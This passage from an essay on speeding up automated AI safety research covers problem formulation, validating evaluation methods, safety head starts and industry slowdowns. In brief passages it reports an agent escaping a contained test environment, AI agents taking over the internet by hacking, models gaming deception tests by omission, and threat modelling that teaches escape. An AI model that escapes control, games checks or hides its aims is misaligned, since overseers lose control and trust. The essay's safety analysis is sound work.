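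Africa thinks the third kind of work holds back most of his team's research. Three of its five research programmes hadn't yet found the right precise questions. For example, researchers who suspect that a model has a stable persona could define the persona as a pattern in the model's internal activity, or as a state the model tends to return to. The first definition requires looking inside the model, and the second requires disturbing its behaviour to see whether it recovers. An AI can suggest many definitions, but somebody has to recognise which one captures the original worry.

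He therefore advises funders to stop paying for people whose main job is implementation, and to fund open-ended technical work and problem formulation. He thinks his own team should concentrate on formulating problems and choosing directions, and build tools that hand the rest to AI. He also favours hiring many researchers with good taste, though with low confidence.

Africa admits that the evidence about formulating problems is thin, and he knew of no good benchmark for that skill. Later results mostly fit his ordering. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts when it had a score to raise, but METR's staff found that none of the model-designed evaluations were useful.

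Even the modest gain he expects from AI as a brainstorming partner would matter. In the earlier example, a project went 2.7 times faster while 30% of the work stayed at human speed. If AI also doubled people's speed on that 30%, the total speedup would rise to about 4.5 times.

This strategy mainly increases the amount of human work, so it is limited by the supply of experienced researchers. Funders can pay for more AI agents within days, but researchers take years to gain experience. Paying for agents might even shrink the future supply, because junior researchers usually develop taste by running experiments themselves and seeing what fails. Directing agents might teach them faster, since they would see more results each month, but nobody has shown that it does.

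People can also prepare work for AI to do later. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends writing detailed research proposals now, so that an AI needs fewer new ideas to carry them out. It also recommends that researchers publish failed experiments and record their brainstorming sessions, because AI has little safety research to learn from and published papers show mainly the results. These records might help AI contribute sooner and human researchers produce more.

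### Using experiments to learn how to judge arguments

Carlsmith proposes that developers first automate empirical alignment research, where experiments expose many of the AI's mistakes. They would then use a great deal of that research to find out how people can evaluate conceptual work. Anthropic's automated researchers have begun the first step, although people still choose their tests.

One of his examples for the second step uses string theory, a field that few people can judge. A developer keeps some recent results out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory well then try to reach the same results with the model's help. They might use AI debate, or have the model divide the problem into smaller parts. The researchers compare the physicists' answers with the results the experts had reached. If the physicists do much better with one of these methods than without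 it, the method has helped them judge work beyond their own knowledge.

Automated researchers could try hundreds of variations and repeat the test in specialised areas of cryptography or mathematics. They could also suggest new methods, which are easy to test once somebody has thought of them. Carlsmith doesn't know how much the methods can achieve. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new string theory, even after hearing AIs debate it. But at first, developers only need to evaluate research as good as that of top human experts, not superhuman research.

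#### Would success carry over?

Success with string theory would be limited evidence that a method works for safety assessments. Much of string theory is mathematics, so an honest AI can often point to the exact step where an opponent goes wrong. A safety assessment combines uncertain findings that may rest on the same false assumption. The test also rewards agreement with experts, who can be wrong on hard-to-supervise tasks. Failure would be more informative, because a method that can't help physicists with string theory probably shouldn't be used to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

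Carlsmith suggests several tests that are closer to conceptual research. Researchers could use narrow philosophical questions on which experts agree, or put subtle mistakes into arguments and see whether AI helps people find mistakes they had missed. They could ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. They could also build a simulated society, have AIs predict what a new policy would do there, and run the simulation to check the predictions.

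Forecasting seems the most promising of these. A forecast combines many kinds of evidence, as a safety assessment does, and the eventual answer doesn't depend on what experts believe. However, forecasters usually have precedents to learn from, such as earlier elections, and there is no precedent for an AI takeover.

Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious version of the same bet, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason differently, for example by giving more weight to intuition or to simple theories. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, then ask the best performer the uncheckable ones. This could fail if the two kinds of question reward different reasoning. In ethics, for instance, an AI might reason perfectly from the wrong starting intuitions. The bet looks better for safety assessments, because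 whether a model will try to seize power is a factual question, even if people learn the answer too late.

Researchers can partly measure how well a method carries over from one field to another. They could choose the method that works best on string theory, then test it unchanged on cryptography and forecasting. If it led people to the right answer 90% of the time in string theory, 75% in cryptography and 60% in forecasting (invented figures), nobody should expect 90% on safety assessments. Testing in a single field isn't enough, as shown by the weak-to-strong method that did far better on mathematics than on code.

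If the plan works, AI can help with conceptual research sooner. The plan might also postpone the danger. Carlsmith expects automated experiments to produce evidence of danger that could persuade people to hold back AI development. But the second step needs good judgement about which tests resemble the real problem, and for now people have to supply that judgement.

### Turning vague concerns into measurements

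The forecast compares seven factors and ranks poor feedback as the biggest reason that safety research is harder to automate than capabilities research. It therefore recommends turning more safety problems into tasks with scores that AI can improve. Researchers could train small models to misbehave in a known way and measure how well different methods detect the misbehaviour, or build simulated contests in which one AI tries to cause harm and another tries to stop it.

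In the forecast, alignment theory, the hardest area to automate, scores only 1.38 out of 10 for feedback. If better measures raised that to AI control's score of 4.38, alignment theory's overall score would rise from 4.04 to about 4.9. That would put it above scalable oversight but still below the other three safety areas, because theory also depends on new insights and long tasks.

Africa thinks better ways to check claims about alignment would do more than anything else to speed up AI's work on formulating problems and choosing directions. For example, a tool could quickly turn a proposed definition into predictions that an experiment can test. Researchers could then discard bad definitions in an afternoon instead of arguing about them for months, and an AI could try many definitions, much as agents already try many training methods.

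Research could drift toward whatever people can measure. Suppose a funder supports two teams. One uses AI to reduce sycophancy and reports a better score every week, while the other spends a year working out how an AI might hide its aims and produces one uncertain argument. The first team will look more productive, and AI will widen the difference because it speeds up measured work most. The funder could end up with good solutions to the easier problems and nobody working on the hardest one.

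A bad measure can also be worse than none. If a test for deception detects only false statements, agents may train a model to mislead people by leaving things out, and its score will improve. Using several dissimilar tests helps, as it did in the Anthropic study of ten failures, and so does keeping some tests hidden. Neither precaution protects against a concern that no test covers, so somebody still needs to look for problems the tests miss.

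Making a problem checkable lets AI help with it sooner. People first have to choose and validate the measures, which seems a good use of scarce experienced researchers, provided that some of them keep working on questions without a measure.

### Training judgement directly

Developers could also try to teach judgement instead of waiting for it to emerge from other training. Carlsmith considers this for philosophy, which he thinks AI needs because human concepts don't settle every new case. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with similar values may extend them to this case differently, and there may be no objectively correct way to do it.

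He separates the ability to do philosophy well from the disposition to do it. Sufficiently advanced AI will probably have the ability, so he worries more about whether it will reason in ways that people would endorse. But he notes that timing matters when people want help from earlier systems. The ability might arrive sooner if developers collect special data and put in the effort, as they do for other skills.

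Developers could start with examples of excellent philosophical reasoning. Carlsmith is most interested in examples of people applying a principle to an unfamiliar case in practice, because academic papers mostly contain broad theoretical arguments. Developers could also train related skills, such as legal analysis and well-calibrated forecasting. Experts could grade reasoning that they couldn't have produced themselves. To learn where an AI's reasoning leads, developers could let it reflect on its own principles, or even modify itself, in a safely contained setting.

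A commenter on the essay doubts that these methods are enough. Human grading is slow and expensive, and there is no trustworthy final answer to check it against. Philosophers disagree so much that many of their methods and conclusions must be wrong, so an AI that learns from them will learn some of their mistakes. The commenter also fears that AIs might surpass people at most things while still being bad at philosophy, and that by then it could be too late to stop. The commenter later saw one narrow way out, because the AIs might realise they were bad at philosophy and understand why that was a reason to pause.

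This criticism applies more to ethics than to the judgement that alignment researchers need first. Carlsmith would leave the more delicate philosophical questions until safe AIs can help with them. Early training could therefore focus on narrower skills, such as noticing that ten papers share an assumption or deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Experts can teach these skills with examples, though there are still few of them.

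#### The risk of speeding up capabilities

Training of this kind is meant to help AI contribute to safety research sooner, but it could also speed up dangerous capabilities, because capabilities researchers need judgement too. Carlsmith isn't very worried about this, because companies already spend so much on capabilities that he expects safety researchers to add relatively little. He also thinks people can gain a lot by making full use of AI's abilities as they appear, without speeding up their arrival.

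On the two-date model's starting figures, training that brings AI's help with safety research forward by a year is worthwhile, as a rough standard, if it brings the danger forward by less than nine months. Training that improves AI judgement probably meets this standard if capabilities researchers can already work around poor judgement, because they would then gain less from the improvement than safety researchers would.

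Which skills developers teach also matters. The forecast's author suggests speeding up AI progress in philosophical thinking, forecasting and threat modelling, once someone has studied which skills would help safety most. Threat modelling is riskier than it sounds, because an AI that is good at imagining how a model could escape control also knows more about how to escape. Teaching negotiation would be worse, because poor social judgement may be one of the few things preventing AI from taking control by outwitting people, and alignment researchers don't need an AI that is good at politics.

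### Giving safety research a head start

Developers also decide who uses a new model first. The forecast suggests that a company could reserve each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on improving future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that cites Reuters.

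A wait like this delays the danger by less time than the wait lasts, because the company can keep doing capabilities research with its previous model and loses only the extra speed the new one would have provided. The table shows the delay if that research is 1.2 times or twice as fast with the new model as with the old one.

| Length of wait | Delay if the new model is 1.2 times as fast | Delay if it is twice as fast |
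|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop. For the sake of argument, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts rapidly improving itself. Six such waits would total twelve weeks, but by the table's figures they would delay capabilities by only two to six weeks.

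Safety researchers could gain more from the wait than capabilities research loses, since they could have the new model to themselves. Fourteen days is enough to run seven of the 48-hour searches in the Anthropic study of ten failures, one after another, but not enough for people to evaluate difficult work. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in Claude's attack on AES, and cryptography is much easier to check than a safety assessment. A short head start therefore mainly helps with safety work that can be checked quickly. It would help more if safety teams followed the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn's recommendation to build research systems in advance that could use a new model on its first day.

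A company could also reserve a fixed share of its computing power for automated safety research, as the forecast's author proposes. Agents need computing power to run, so the share determines how much AI labour safety research gets. In the model, this increases how much AI adds each year but doesn't make good judgement arrive sooner. Adding agents today would mostly produce extra measured results, which people would have to read. The reserve would be more useful once AI can judge its own work, but a company in a race would then be under the most pressure to use those agents for capabilities, which is a reason to promise a share early.

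Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* would make such a promise easier to check, because it includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. The snapshot does not commit Anthropic to any allocation, though the company expects the figures to change if AI developers agree to slow down together.

### Slowing down on purpose

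Deliberately slowing AI development can postpone dangers that the lag barely delays, such as hacking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of AI agents could take over much of the internet by hacking computers. More human work and earlier AI help could improve defences, but only slower development would give people longer to build them.

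Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. He believes a pause in 2023 would have done little for alignment research, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive people in any significant way. He still opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

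His argument fits the modelling result that a pause is more useful once AI can help. But so far AI can help with only part of alignment research. If good judgement requires more powerful models, slowing their development also delays AI's help with the rest. Time gained now would therefore be most useful if researchers used it to get better judgement from existing models, through training and through tests like those Carlsmith proposes.

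Companies have so far slowed down much less than that. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed training. Parekh says the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If people and today's AI together complete 2.7 units of safety work a year, as in an earlier example, a six-week delay allows time for about 0.3 more units.

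OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a contained test environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

One company can't postpone the danger by more than its lead over the next. If its closest rival is two months behind, a leader that waits six months delays the danger by only two. This is why both companies want common rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the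 rules.

OpenAI suggests setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Developers measure it after pretraining, so it misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. A company that reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

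Such a limit could make AI's judgement lag further. If a Redwood Research author is right that judgement comes mostly from pretraining, the limit would restrict the training that improves judgement and push companies toward training that mainly improves checkable skills. AI could then get better at hacking and automated research without getting much better at evaluating safety. A sensible limit would also need to cover training for checkable skills.

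Somebody also has to check that companies keep their promises. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. But evaluators' access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence, as METR's redacted assessment of the company shows.

Evaluators with enough access could probably verify a 14-day wait from a company's records of how it used a model. It would be much harder to verify that safeguards were good enough to pass one of OpenAI's proposed limits, because that takes a safety assessment. If AI's judgement still lags when a company reaches the limit, people will have to do most of that assessment.
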